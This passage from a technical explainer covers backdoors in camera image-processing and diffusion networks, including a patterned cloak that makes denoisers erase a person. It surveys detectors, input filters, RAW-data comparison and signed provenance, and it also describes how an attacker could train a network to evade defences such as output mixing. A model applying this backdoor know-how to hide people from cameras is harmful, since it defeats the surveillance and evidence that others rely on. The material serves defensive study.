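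The tester doesn't need the model's weights, but the company running the model must provide its noise predictions. Wang and colleagues compared this approach with three earlier ones. T2IShield examines which parts of the picture the model links to each word, UFID compares several finished pictures, and NaviT2I measures activity inside the model at the first step. The table gives each method's accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model. Half of the requests contained the trigger, so guessing would score 50%. Of T2IShield's two versions, the table shows the one with the better average.

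| Effect of the trigger | T2IShield | UFID | NaviT2I | TNC-Detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a small picture (trigger is one character) | 50.9% | 50.9% | 91.4% | 93.8% |
| Adds a small picture (trigger is a sentence) | 51.1% | 58.9% | 74.5% | 91.2% |
| Replaces the whole picture | 72.4% | 91.9% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Turns a dog into a zebra | 49.1% | 54.2% | 63.4% | 74.4% |
| Turns a dog into a toy dog | 59.1% | 66.7% | 52.7% | 74.9% |

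TNC-Detect did best in every row, averaging 86.1% against 75.1% for NaviT2I. All the methods were best at detecting the replacement of a whole picture. Swapping one object is closer to what an attacker would want from a photo editor, and TNC-Detect was wrong about a quarter of the time on those attacks.

The separate study by Lin and colleagues helps explain T2IShield's results. T2IShield depends on the trigger making the links for different words look alike. Lin and colleagues saw this similarity in a backdoor that replaces the whole picture, but not in EvilEdit, the attack behind the dog and zebra row.

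Detection was somewhat less accurate on a larger model, SDXL, averaging 78.5% over four attacks. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium doesn't predict noise in the same way, so Wang and colleagues compared successive images instead. They detected the two small-picture attacks with 76.7% and 85.4% accuracy, while NaviT2I did little better than guessing.

These figures are for recognising requests that contain the trigger. An auditor who runs a thousand ordinary requests through a backdoored model will see only ordinary-looking predictions. Trigger inversion could in principle expose a backdoor before anyone uses it. Wang and colleagues list several methods that apply trigger inversion to diffusion models, but only to unconditional ones, which generate pictures without a prompt.

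Once the method has flagged a triggered request, a companion method can use it to repair the model. A language model writes 100 longer versions of the request, and a clean diffusion model produces a normal picture for each. The companion method then fine-tunes the backdoored model towards normal behaviour, but only at the stages where the predictions jumped. The maker doesn't have to work out which words form the trigger. The repair took about three minutes on one powerful graphics card.

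| Effect of the trigger | Attack success before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a small picture (one character) | 100% | 0% |
| Adds a small picture (sentence) | 100% | 0% |
| Turns a dog into a zebra | 46.8% | 4% |
| Turns a dog into a toy dog | 92.9% | 2% |

According to the paper, the repair "invalidates an average of 98.5% of triggered samples". That figure includes samples on which the attack would have failed anyway. Before the repair, the attack's average success rate was 84.9%, so the repair lowered it by about 83 percentage points, which is still a very good result.

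Average FID on clean requests hardly changed, from 42.9 to 42.4, because a large improvement in the toy-dog model, from 54.8 to 35.1, offset worse scores for the other three models. For the sentence trigger, FID rose from 41.2 to 46.6.

It's uncertain how much of this would apply to a camera. The researchers put every trigger in the text, but a zoom model receives a photograph, and an editing model may receive both text and a photograph. They mention an earlier method, DADet, which checks diffusion models that take an image as input for unusually little variety in their output. A zoom model's pictures should vary little even without a backdoor, because the photograph determines most of what they show.

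Having too few steps could also be a problem for TNC-Detect. It was 96.5% accurate with 20 steps, the fewest the researchers tried. If a phone maker shortened the process to a single step to save time, there would be no neighbouring predictions to compare.

### When the attacker knows the test

A supplier who knows how the maker will test a network can run the same test before delivery and change the network until it passes. A failed test is therefore much stronger evidence than a passed one. Zhu and colleagues do not report testing trigger inversion against a network trained to evade it.

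Wang and colleagues tried to defeat their own detector. When they trained a backdoored model to keep its noise predictions steady, detection got worse, but the model's pictures also got worse, with or without the trigger. They also tried to confine two backdoors to the late steps that the detector doesn't monitor, but neither backdoor worked.

Users can often choose how closely a diffusion model follows their request, and this setting changes the size of the noise predictions. Detection became much less accurate when the clean baseline came from a different setting, so each setting needs its own baseline.

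### Hardening the software that uses the picture

A maker may be able to limit the damage from a backdoor that it can't find. If the backdoor adds a faint pattern to mislead a classifier, the maker can train the classifier to resist such patterns. In adversarial training, a search looks for the small change $\delta$ to each training picture that most confuses the classifier $C_w$, and the classifier then learns to label the changed picture correctly:

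$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\; \max_{|\delta|\le 4}\; L\big(C_w(x+\delta),\,\text{label}\big)$$

Jiang and colleagues allowed changes of up to four brightness levels per pixel during retraining. The retraining weakened the I2I attack on classifiers but lowered their accuracy by about three points. For object detectors, it lowered mean average precision by about 3.1 points.

This defence works only when the image still contains the information the software needs. For example, if the denoiser has replaced a person with a wall, more training will not help a detector find that person.

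### Splitting the training data

A maker that trains its own network on outside images can limit how much any one contributor affects the result. Deep Partition Aggregation, a method for classifiers, divides the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and lets them vote. An altered example affects only the classifier trained on its part. If 60 of 100 classifiers vote "cat" and 40 vote "dog", nine altered examples can change at most nine votes, which leaves "cat" ahead 51 to 49. This guarantee is called a certificate because it holds however those examples are altered.

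With restoration networks, the maker could take the median of several networks' outputs at each pixel, instead of a vote on a label. Suppose five networks, one of them backdoored, process a photograph of someone in the cloak. At one pixel of the fabric, the clean networks give 198, 200, 201 and 203, and the backdoored network gives 90, the brightness of the wall behind. The median is 200, so the person stays in the picture. Whatever value the backdoored network gives, the median will lie between the two middle values of the clean networks, 200 and 201.

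Random splitting would be impractical against a contributor with many poisoned pairs. If 1% of 10,000 pairs are poisoned, the 100 bad pairs could fall into 100 different parts. To guarantee that most parts are clean, the maker would need at least 201 parts. Each would have about 50 pairs, which is probably too few to train a good denoiser. Splitting the data by contributor would work better because, with five contributors and five networks, a dishonest contributor could corrupt only one network, however many bad pairs they supplied.

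Running five networks on every frame would take five times the computation, so the maker might train a single network to imitate the median and put only that one in the camera. The guarantee would then cover the pictures that network learned from, but not the network itself.

The median argument is simple arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the pictures would be good enough to sell. Each network would learn from less data, and taking the median of slightly different textures could blur them. Jiang Wenbo's group and the cloak researchers tested neither partitioned nor certified training, so their results don't show how much image quality a camera maker would lose.

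## Checks and filters applied when a photograph is taken

A camera shipped with a backdoored network can still check each photograph as it is taken. It briefly holds both the network's input and its output, so it can filter the input, test it for a trigger, or compare it with the output. A guard or a court that receives only the finished picture has much less information to check.

### Filtering the input

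A faint trigger depends on small differences in brightness, so a filter that discards those differences might destroy it. Jiang and colleagues tried two such filters on photographs just before their backdoored networks processed them. One reduced the bit depth by rounding each brightness value to one of fewer levels, and the other compressed the image.

Rounding hardly weakened the attack. Compression weakened it, but consistently did more damage to the network's output on ordinary photographs. Compressing the input enough to stop the backdoor would therefore probably ruin the network's normal output first.

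Rounding probably failed because it preserves most of the trigger along with most of the photograph. The trigger changes each colour value by up to 15 levels out of 255. If the filter keeps only 16 of these levels, spaced 17 apart, a value raised by 15 still moves up to the next kept level about 88% of the time. Rounding adds an error of only about 5 levels, small next to the noise of 25 levels in the standard denoising benchmark.

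Guo, Wen and colleagues tested BadSR with the same two filters, but applied them to the low-resolution images in the poisoned dataset before training networks on it. With reduced bit depth, the attack still succeeded at least 70% of the time on every network. JPEG compression lowered the success rate gradually as image quality fell, with a sharp drop on ESRGAN. Because the filters cleaned the dataset before training, the test doesn't show what would happen if a camera filtered its input after an attacker had trained the network on unfiltered triggers.

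A network may be able to learn a trigger in its filtered form. A supplier who knew that the camera would compress its input could compress the poisoned images before training. Research on adversarial examples points to a similar risk. Zhang and colleagues tested JPEG compression as a defence for a classifier, which labelled 33% of images correctly under a simple attack but only 0.08% under an attack designed to get around filters.

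Neither filter is likely to help against the cloak. The cloak networks recognise the fabric through noise about five times as large as the rounding error in the example above. A filter strong enough to hide the fabric's pattern would also hide much of what the camera is supposed to record.

### Blending photographs to expose a trigger

Instead of destroying a trigger, the camera could try to detect it. STRIP, a test for classifiers, blends the incoming image with many others and records the label each blend receives. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a trigger keeps forcing the same label, whereas an ordinary image's label changes from blend to blend. STRIP measures this with entropy:

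$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability the classifier gives to label $k$. The entropy is zero if the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 1 for every blend, and 2 if it divides the probability equally among four labels. STRIP flags images whose blends have unusually low entropy.

A denoiser produces no labels, so Jiang and colleagues measured how much its output images differed. They blended the image under test with each of 400 clean images, ran the network on every blend, and computed the LPIPS distance between each output and the network's output for the unblended image. If the trigger still worked after blending, the network would produce the attacker's image nearly every time, and the distances would be small.

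When Jiang and colleagues tested STRIP on the denoiser DPIR, triggered and clean images gave almost the same range of distances, so STRIP could not distinguish them. They explain that blending destroyed the trigger. An equal blend halves a change of 15 levels to 7.5 and overlays a second photograph. The network then treats the blend as an ordinary photograph, so the blending prevents the behaviour the test is meant to detect.

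The researchers tried only their own calculated pattern. A bold patch might survive blending, and STRIP might then catch a replacement backdoor that uses one. STRIP would still be a poor test for the cloak, because the background that fills the gap would change with each blend.

STRIP also requires a lot of computation. Testing every frame of a video at 30 frames a second would take 12,000 extra runs of the network each second. Testing one frame a minute would take only about seven a second, but an intruder could cross the camera's view between tests.

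### Processing the RAW data a second way

A camera can check for a backdoor without any information about the trigger by comparing the suspect network's picture with a second picture of the same scene made without the network. A conventional ISP can make the second picture from the same RAW data. If someone in the cloak walks past, the person appears in the grainy conventional picture but is missing from the network's clean one. The camera can compare the two before it discards the RAW data, so it needs almost no extra storage.

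A camera can compare the output of a denoiser or super-resolution network with its input, just as a manufacturer would compare the two images in a training pair.

Comparing the network's output with a conventional picture should make the cloak easy to find. In the video tests by Zhu and colleagues, the fabric differed from the true background by about 125 brightness levels (converted from PSNR), and the networks' fills differed from that background by 30 to 34. The fabric and the fill must therefore have differed by at least about 90 levels. A clean network's output also differs from a conventional picture, because it may brighten shadows, sharpen edges or shift colours. But the typical error of Zhu and colleagues' clean RAW-to-colour networks was 24 levels, and even a steady mismatch of that size is much smaller than 90.

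An attacker would find it hard to train the network to evade this check, because the network's picture can match the conventional one only if it shows the person. The attacker could choose a fabric close in colour to the background, but that works only in front of some backgrounds.

Legitimate enhancement would still cause false alarms. Removing haze can change a distant building by more than 90 levels, and a network that merges several exposures may put a waving arm in a different place from the conventional ISP. At 30 frames a second, a security camera records about 2.6 million frames a day, so false alarms in one frame out of 10,000 would add up to 259 a day. To reduce them, the camera could ignore any difference that is small in area or lasts less than a second or two.

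As with training pairs, the camera could also run a person detector on both pictures and raise an alarm only when the detector finds a person in the conventional picture who is missing from the network's. An unpoisoned network should rarely cause this, since denoising normally makes people easier to detect. An attack that adds a person would cause the opposite disagreement, which is harder to interpret because an unpoisoned network can cause it too.

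After an alarm, the camera could cut out the region that vanished, paste it into stored photographs and run the network on them. If the region disappears every time, it probably contains a trigger. SentiNet, a defence for classifiers, uses a similar idea to find small triggers that work in any picture. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues tested this check or any other that compares the photograph with a second picture.

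Zhang and colleagues' defence against adversarial examples is the closest precedent. They estimated RAW data from a suspicious colour image, converted the data with both a learned ISP and a conventional one, and took a weighted average of the results, with 70% of the weight on the learned ISP's. The table shows how often a classifier labelled the resulting images correctly under one simple attack.

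| Picture given to the classifier | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Conventional ISP only | 64.3% |
| Learned ISP only | 65.4% |
| Weighted average | 66.0% |

The classifier did nearly as well with the conventional picture as with the learned one, which is encouraging for a camera that would use the conventional picture only as a check. Zhang and colleagues had adjusted their conventional ISP by hand until its pictures looked like the originals, and a camera maker could do the same to reduce false alarms. However, the researchers didn't test backdoors, and they estimated the RAW data from finished images instead of taking it from a sensor.

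The comparison may need few extra resources. Hanwha Vision's camera chip, for example, already combines AI noise reduction with a conventional ISP. The camera also doesn't have to compare every frame at full size. If it checks one frame a second instead of 30, at a quarter of the width and height, it processes one 480th as many pixels, though a distant person might then be too small to detect.

### Using a second network

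A maker could use another trained network to produce the second picture. That picture would look more like the main one, so comparing them would cause fewer false alarms. The check works only if an attacker has not corrupted both networks. Using different designs does not ensure this, since U-Net and Restormer both learned to respond to the cloak from poisoned data. Two networks trained on the same poisoned dataset could therefore erase the same person from both pictures, and comparing the pictures would not reveal it.

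To be fully independent, the networks need separate training data and preferably separate suppliers. That is difficult because much restoration research relies on the same few public datasets. A conventional ISP avoids the problem because it has no training data to poison, though an insider could still tamper with its code. The maker should also write its own comparison software, since a dishonest supplier could make the software report that the pictures match.

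Some attacks change the picture too little for a pixel comparison to detect, such as the version of the I2I backdoor that adds a faint pattern to make a classifier mislabel the picture. The camera could run the classifier on both pictures and compare the labels. But the classifiers in the I2I tests mislabelled roughly three in ten ordinary photographs after denoising, so the labels might often differ without any attack.

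### Mixing the input into the output

Zhu and colleagues discuss a simpler defence that doesn't need a detector or an alarm. The camera mixes some of the original input into the finished picture, so that an erased person shows through as a ghost. With $x$ as the input and $\alpha$ as its share, the final picture is

$$(1-\alpha)\,f_\theta(x) + \alpha\,x$$

Suppose a cloak with a brightness of 200 is in front of a wall with a brightness of 100, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The network fills in the cloaked area at 100, and the mixture has a brightness of 120. An attentive guard should be able to see a figure 20 levels brighter than the wall, at least if the wall is plain.

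The mixture also brings back a fifth of the noise. With the standard benchmark's noise, that would lower the PSNR of Zhu and colleagues' clean U-Net denoiser from 33.4 to about 31.7 dB, if the returning noise is unrelated to the network's own errors. Zhu and colleagues list this loss of quality as one drawback. Another is that the input and output may have different formats, as when a network turns RAW data into a colour picture. The camera would first have to convert the RAW data into a colour picture by another method, and it could then compare the two pictures instead of mixing them.

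Their third objection is the most serious. An attacker who knows about the mixing can include it in the training. In the example, the network would learn to paint the cloaked area 75 instead of 100, because

$$0.8 \times 75 + 0.2 \times 200 = 100$$

and the ghost disappears. The maker could make this harder by choosing $\alpha$ after the supplier delivers the network. If the attacker trained for 0.2 and the camera uses 0.3, the area comes out at 112.5 and a faint figure returns. Dark backgrounds would also cause trouble for the attacker. If the wall had a brightness of 20, the network would have to output a negative brightness to cancel the cloak, which it can't do if the camera limits its output to the normal range before mixing.

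Zhu and colleagues report no tests of mixing, whether or not the attacker expects it. Comparing the two pictures seems the better use of the input, because mixing adds noise to every photograph.

### Looking for edits in the finished picture

A viewer who has only the output can try software designed to find edited areas. Zhu and colleagues tested two existing programs on pictures from their cloak networks. IID-Net is designed to find inpainting, and ManTraNet many kinds of forgery, including pasted and removed objects. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC, also called AUROC), on which guessing scores 0.5. The last column estimates the share of tampering each program would find if it also flagged 5% of untouched material, assuming that its scores follow bell curves of equal width.

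| Program | Network | AUC | Estimated detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| IID-Net | Both | 0.5 or less | 5% or less |
| ManTraNet | U-Net | 0.88 | About 51% |
| ManTraNet | Restormer | 0.70 | About 18% |

IID-Net did no better than chance, although it was designed to detect inpainting, which the backdoor uses. ManTraNet did better, especially on images inpainted by U-Net. Zhu and colleagues attribute its weaker results on Restormer to that network's more realistic fills. An attacker who used a stronger network would therefore get better fills and leave less evidence.

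These programs depend largely on differences between an edited area and the rest of the photograph. If an editor pastes a smooth patch of wall over a person in a grainy photograph, the grain stops at the edge of the patch, and a program can find that edge even if a viewer can't. A backdoored denoiser leaves no such edge, because it removes the grain from the whole picture and invents wall where the person was in the same pass. Any later compression affects the real and invented areas alike.

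Ordinary editing tools can cause the same problem. *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of using a generative model to change part of a photograph. Someone can paste only the changed area into the original, or keep the model's new version of the whole photograph. Existing programs can locate the edit in a pasted version but do this poorly in a fully regenerated one. Detectors of AI-generated images can recognise regenerated photographs as synthetic, but they don't show which part was changed.

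A detector that gives only a yes-or-no result is of little use for a camera with a learned ISP, because a network has processed every picture the camera takes. Mareen and colleagues cite evidence that authentic photographs can set off these detectors after a generative model has processed them without changing their content. A camera with generative zoom might therefore cause false alarms even if nobody has tampered with it.

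### Newer detectors

Research on detecting inpainted areas is still underdeveloped. Yan, Hong and colleagues (2025) say in *COCO-Inpaint* that existing methods mainly target pasted and duplicated areas. They provide a benchmark with 238,302 inpainted images from six models. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025) describes benchmarks for local edits as considerably less mature than those for wholly synthetic images.

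Mareen and colleagues retrained older programs on regenerated photographs, which helped the programs locate the edits. But when the edits were in random places instead of on objects, the retrained programs showed a moderate bias towards objects, because they had partly learned to mark the things people tend to edit. That bias would be especially unhelpful against the cloak, which leaves an empty piece of background where the person was.

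The retrained programs might also fail on pictures from a network they were not trained on. Both kinds of detector did worse on edits by the newer FLUX.1 models. Applying generative super-resolution after an edit greatly weakened the traces the detectors rely on. A phone that enhances its pictures this way could accidentally erase evidence of an earlier attack.

In *DiffusionPrint*, Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos (2026) look for a trace that regeneration doesn't erase. They train a network on patches of 64 by 64 pixels. The network learns to give similar descriptions to a real patch and to copies of it that several image generators have reconstructed without changing the content, but different descriptions to patches that a generator has invented. Training concentrates on the invented patches that most resemble real ones, and on the real patches that most resemble invented ones, so that the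 network can't rely on obvious differences.

Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos added this signal to three existing systems for locating edits, and the results were up to 28% better than with an older signal based on camera noise. The method also worked on generators not in its training data. A cloak network similarly reconstructs most of the picture and invents the rest, so the same approach might work on its output. But they trained on diffusion models, and a small denoiser may leave quite different traces. A maker could plant backdoors in its own test networks and train a detector on their fills. Zhu and colleagues also recommend developing specialised forgery detectors but don't build one.

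### Shadows, reflections and the empty scene

Checks on the physical scene don't depend on how a network generates pixels. Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for shadows and reflections that don't match the visible objects, because the cloak networks often leave the wearer's shadow or reflection behind. They cite earlier forensic work that exposed faked photographs this way. They show a few example pictures of their own but report no detection or false-alarm rates.

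A standing person's shadow begins at their feet, so if one begins in the middle of an open floor with nobody there, something is probably missing from the image. However, a hanging sign or a bird can also cast a detached shadow, and diffuse light may leave no clear shadow at all. A shadow alone proves little, because the person casting it may be standing outside the frame. Similarly, a window can reflect someone standing behind the camera.

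The owner of a fixed security camera could also check new footage against earlier pictures of the same place. Zhu and colleagues scored their video fills in a similar way, by comparing them with a picture of the empty background. The typical errors of 30 to 34 levels are several times larger than a working denoiser's, so a patch of unexplained change would move across the picture as the wearer walked. A program that looks for such changes might report movement where the guard sees nobody.

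Much of that error probably comes from background detail that the network can't predict. In front of a plain wall, the fill could match the archive almost exactly, so the program would find nothing. Moving leaves, passing headlights and changes in daylight would cause false alarms. This check therefore suits a cluttered indoor corridor with steady lighting much better than a dark yard.

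## Provenance records for datasets, models and photographs

A provenance record lists where a file came from and what people did to it, whereas a detector that examines a finished picture must infer this history from the pixels. A digital signature makes later changes to the record detectable. To sign a file, its owner runs it through a calculation that uses a secret number, the private key. Anyone can check the resulting signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key could have produced it.

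A camera maker can keep provenance records for its training images and networks, and a camera can attach one to each photograph. But a signature will still be valid if someone tampered with the file before it was signed.

### Hashes and logs for training images

A dataset's record starts with hashes, the short file fingerprints that can protect web datasets when domains expire. SHA-256, a common type, produces 256-bit hashes, so the chance that an altered file happens to have the same hash as the original is about 1 in $10^{77}$. A manifest lists every file with its hash. The hashes for 10,000 training pairs take up only 640 kilobytes. Someone who can replace images on a server may also be able to replace the manifest, so the dataset's maker should sign it.

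Suppose a contractor shoots 500 image pairs for a camera maker. The maker records the files' hashes in a manifest when they arrive and trains its network a month later. If an intruder swaps 100 of the target images during that month, their hashes will no longer match the manifest, and the maker can stop the training. But if the contractor altered those images before delivery, the manifest contains the hashes of the altered files, so checking against it won't reveal the change.

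The maker therefore has to inspect the data before signing it. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, places methods for attesting a dataset's integrity after the removal of poisoned examples. The NSA, CISA, FBI and Australian Signals Directorate recommend checking a dataset as far as possible before accepting it, and signing it on arrival. They also advise checking the database's certificate again before every training run, and stopping the run for a full audit if the check fails.

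The agencies also want a log of every change. When someone crops or resizes an image permanently, the database should keep the new version as a separate entry, signed by the person who made it. Nobody should be able to rewrite old entries unnoticed. One way to ensure this is to include the previous hash in each new one. If $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry and $H$ the hash function,

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

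Changing the third entry then changes every hash from $h_3$ onwards. If the maker has given a recent hash to an outsider, an insider can't alter an earlier entry without creating a mismatch.

A log exposes some tampering, even by people with permission to edit. If an entry records that an engineer shrank an image to a quarter of its width, the maker can shrink the original again and compare the results. This check can't expose a false first entry, because there is no earlier file to compare it with.

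Logs also help after an attack. NIST describes "poison forensics", which traces an attack on a finished model back to the training examples responsible. With a log, the model's maker can find out who supplied those examples and examine everything else from the same source.

The agencies suggest that buyers of data and models ask for a formal certificate that the supplier's systems are free from known compromised data. The certificate gives the buyer a written promise to enforce, but it doesn't cover poisoning that nobody has discovered yet. A dishonest supplier could also sign it falsely.

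### Signed weights

Google (2025) calls a model "an uninspectable collection of weights" and recommends signing models so that users can verify where they came from and whether anyone has altered them. OpenSSF, an open-source software security foundation, points out that one team often trains a large model and another deploys it.

The foundation has published a common format for these signatures. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that a publisher lists all the files that belong to a model, such as its weights and configuration, with a hash for each. One signature covers the whole list. The signature is kept in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model. NVIDIA signs each version of its models in this format, and IBM publishes signatures for its Granite models.

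Verifying a model's signature protects a camera maker from someone who alters the model between the publisher and the maker, for example by breaking into a download site. The maker must also check who signed it. The signing format accepts certificates that publishers issue to themselves, so an attacker could upload a backdoored copy with their own valid signature. To guard against this, IBM tells users in its instructions which IBM address should have signed the model.

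A signature does not protect users against a malicious publisher. Jiang and colleagues imagined an attacker who trains a backdoored denoiser and offers it for download. That attacker could sign the network and keep the same key for years. The signature would prove only that the weights had not changed since the attacker signed them.

The maker may also have to change the weights before using them, because camera chips often run networks with less precise numbers to save memory and power. This conversion, called quantization, changes the hash, so the original signature no longer matches the weights in the camera. The maker needs to test and sign the converted version too. A draft that Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force proposes signing both versions, but it is not an agreed standard. The draft cites research from 2025 in which malicious changes to quantized models succeeded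 88.7% of the time while passing standard security checks.

### Linking a network to its training data

A more useful record would show which data and code produced the weights. A supplier could sign a list containing the training settings and the hashes of the dataset's manifest, the training code and the finished weights. The maker could then audit the dataset and read the code, including the loss function. Maruseac and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that they planned to add information about training data to the OpenSSF format, which did not yet include it.

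The supplier's signature on such a list proves only that the supplier made the claim, and the hash could belong to a clean dataset that the supplier never used. To check, the maker would have to repeat the training with the same data, code and settings. Comparing hashes of the two sets of weights would confirm the claim only if the weights were identical, because even a tiny rounding difference gives a completely different hash. NIST notes that machine-learning algorithms have an intrinsic randomness that makes verification harder. If the hashes differed, the maker would have to compare the two networks on test pictures, which would probably miss a backdoor.

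Secure hardware could make the repeated training unnecessary. The agencies recommend secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer where outsiders can't alter a calculation while it runs. An enclave could sign a statement that a particular program produced a particular set of weights from a particular dataset. This would prevent the supplier from training on one dataset and handing over another, but the maker would have to trust the enclave's manufacturer and would still have to inspect the data.

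NIST calls it a "critical open problem" to defend against suppliers who poison a model, perhaps by controlling the training code.

### How a camera signs a photograph

The most common record for photographs is the Content Credential, a signed packet of information attached to the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards body, maintains the specification. To create a credential, a camera computes a hash of the image, puts it in a list with details such as the camera model and the time, signs the list, and adds a certificate that authenticates the signing key. Editing programs that support the standard can add their own signed entries later.

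Anyone who receives the photograph can recompute the hash and check the signatures. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) calls the result "valid" if nobody has changed the picture or its record since signing, and "trusted" if the signer is also on C2PA's list of approved signers. A missing record proves little, because taking a screenshot or exporting the file from some programs removes it. C2PA suggests adding an invisible watermark or storing a numerical fingerprint of the picture, so that people can find the record again.

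Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, explain that the Pixel 10 creates its signing keys in a security chip and keeps them there. Before issuing a certificate, Google's servers check that the phone is genuine, that it started up with approved software, and that the request came from a registered app. Each key signs only one photograph, so nobody can link two photographs by their keys.

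None of these checks would expose a backdoor in the phone's image processing, because the camera app attaches the record to a JPEG, which exists only after the ISP has finished. Suppose a phone maker has bought a backdoored denoiser and built it into its official software. When someone in the patterned cloak walks past, the denoiser replaces them with a wall. The phone is genuine and runs the maker's own software, so it signs the altered picture, and the record is both valid and trusted.

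The provenance record could make the deception more convincing. If the owner erases the person with an AI tool in Google Photos, the app records an AI edit. But if a backdoor erases the person, the camera app doesn't detect the change and records the picture as an ordinary capture.

### Signing inside the sensor

Signing the sensor's readings before any network processes them avoids this problem. Apple (2026) makes a similar argument in its paper on Reference Image, a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro. Apple says people must be able to trust both the sensor and the software that interprets its readings in order to certify what a camera captured. It criticises C2PA-based systems for attaching their records only after capture.

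According to Engadget's *Here's how the iPhone 18 Pro's Apple Reference Image tech works*, the main camera's sensor has its own private key and signs the image data. The phone saves the signed data in DNG (digital negative), a RAW format. A second key, in the phone's security processor, signs other parts of the record. Apple's servers check that the two chips belong to the same phone, to stop anyone from removing a genuine sensor and using it to pass off fake photographs. Signing inside the sensor should also expose the attack in which a device overwrites RAW data on its way to the processor, because the altered data would fail the signature check.

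If the owner wants a reference image, the phone uploads the negative and Apple's servers turn it into a viewable picture. According to Apple's description, quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026), the servers demosaic the data, adjust its tones and compress it, and outside experts can examine the software they use. Apple then signs the finished image. The record also includes one signed timestamp from before the photograph and one from after it. Phones collect a new timestamp about every 15 minutes on average, depending on the network.

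A person erased by the phone's normal processing should still appear in the reference image, and the owner can view the two pictures side by side. This amounts to a signed version of processing the RAW data a second way, and it works only if the second process hasn't been compromised. If Apple's servers used a trained network for demosaicing, an expert wouldn't find a backdoor in its weights by reading the code. An investigator could avoid this problem by developing the negative with a conventional ISP, provided that the negative still exists. After development, the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos folder and erases it 30 days later unless the owner recovers it.

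The mode also covers few photographs. The owner has to turn it on and select it before taking the picture, and it works only with the main camera. It therefore wouldn't help against a backdoor in telephoto processing, although long zoom is one of the more exposed stages. Help Net Security's *Apple is building photo verification for the people who need it most* (2026) reports that the mode was not due to be available in China at launch and that iPhone 18 Pro models in the EU can't capture reference images.

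Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, welcomed Apple's Reference Image feature. He and colleagues at the human-rights group WITNESS began building similar tools about fifteen years ago, when people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. Developers cited in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) were more critical. One objection was that someone can photograph a screen, and the signature would still be genuine because the sensor would accurately record the screen's light.

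Sony addresses the screen problem by checking whether the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject, according to Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service*. Depth data might also help against a removal backdoor, though nobody seems to have tried this. If the camera measured depth without using the suspect network, an erased person would still appear in the depth data as a person-shaped bump where the photo shows a flat wall.

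### Keeping a signed RAW file

A maker that can't put a key in the sensor could have the camera's processor sign the RAW data before the ISP processes it. This needs no new sensor, but an attacker who controlled the software between the sensor and the signature could change the data before it was signed. In either design, the signature helps an investigator only if somebody keeps the RAW file, because a hash alone would confirm that a RAW file was genuine but couldn't show who was in the picture.

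Phones can store RAW images without much difficulty. A twelve-megapixel image at 12 bits per pixel takes 18 megabytes uncompressed, several times as much as a typical JPEG. Video takes far more space. A security camera recording 1920 by 1080 pixels at 30 frames a second would produce about 8 terabytes of RAW data a day. Keeping one frame a minute would reduce that to 4.5 gigabytes but could miss an intruder. It would be better to hold the last minute or so in memory and save it whenever comparing the RAW data with the output raises an alarm. A minute at the full rate is about 5.6 gigabytes, so a cheap camera would have to hold fewer or smaller frames.

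RAW files also reveal more than finished photographs, including whatever the owner later cropped out and small sensor defects that can help identify the camera. Publishing several anonymous RAW files might therefore reveal that one camera took them all, even if each was signed with a different key. Apple avoids publishing the sensor's identity by signing the finished reference image with its own key, but this makes the photographer's anonymity depend on Apple's servers, another objection that InfoQ reported.

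Signed RAW files could also make training data harder to poison. The cloak attack's pasted figures and network-filled targets would not carry a valid sensor signature. An attacker could still photograph an empty corridor from a tripod, photograph it again with someone in the cloak, and submit the two genuinely signed pictures as a training pair. A hundred such pairs, perhaps a few days' work, would make up 1% of a 10,000-pair dataset. To catch them, the maker would still have to compare the two images in each pair.

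### Cameras and phones that sign in 2026

By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies, including editing and checking software as well as cameras, had passed C2PA's conformance tests, which began in June 2025. The table compares some phones and cameras whose makers have announced signing. A camera may sign other kinds of file at a different point, but any signed JPEG contains the ISP's output.

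| Product | What it signs | Point of signing | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max | Sensor data, then a reference image made from it | Before the phone's ISP | Owner must select the mode; main camera only |
| Pixel 10 phones | Every JPEG from the Pixel Camera app | After the ISP | None for the owner |
| Canon EOS R1 and R5 Mark II | Photographs | After the ISP, for any JPEG | Paid activation |
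| Some Sony Alpha cameras | Photographs, and video on some models | After the ISP, for any JPEG | Paid licence |
| Nikon Z6III | Photographs | After the ISP, for any JPEG | Nikon suspended the service in September 2025 |

Canon began offering its system to news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in May (Canon, 2026). Reuters tested both cameras and found that they reliably produced signed records. Canon warns that the capture time comes from the camera's clock and may not be exact. Sony's licence costs $24.99 a year in the US, and photographers also need a free or paid subscription to its checking service. ProVideo Coalition lists five Sony models that could sign video when the feature launched, including the Alpha 1 II and a professional camcorder.

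These products serve photographers, journalists and phone owners. None of them is a security camera, the kind that the cloak attack targets.

### The Nikon Z6III

Even a camera with no backdoor can sign an image it shouldn't, as happened with Nikon's Z6III. A software update in late August 2025 made it the first Nikon camera to support Content Credentials. Within about a week, a user named Adam Horshack had shown how to get around the protection, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*.

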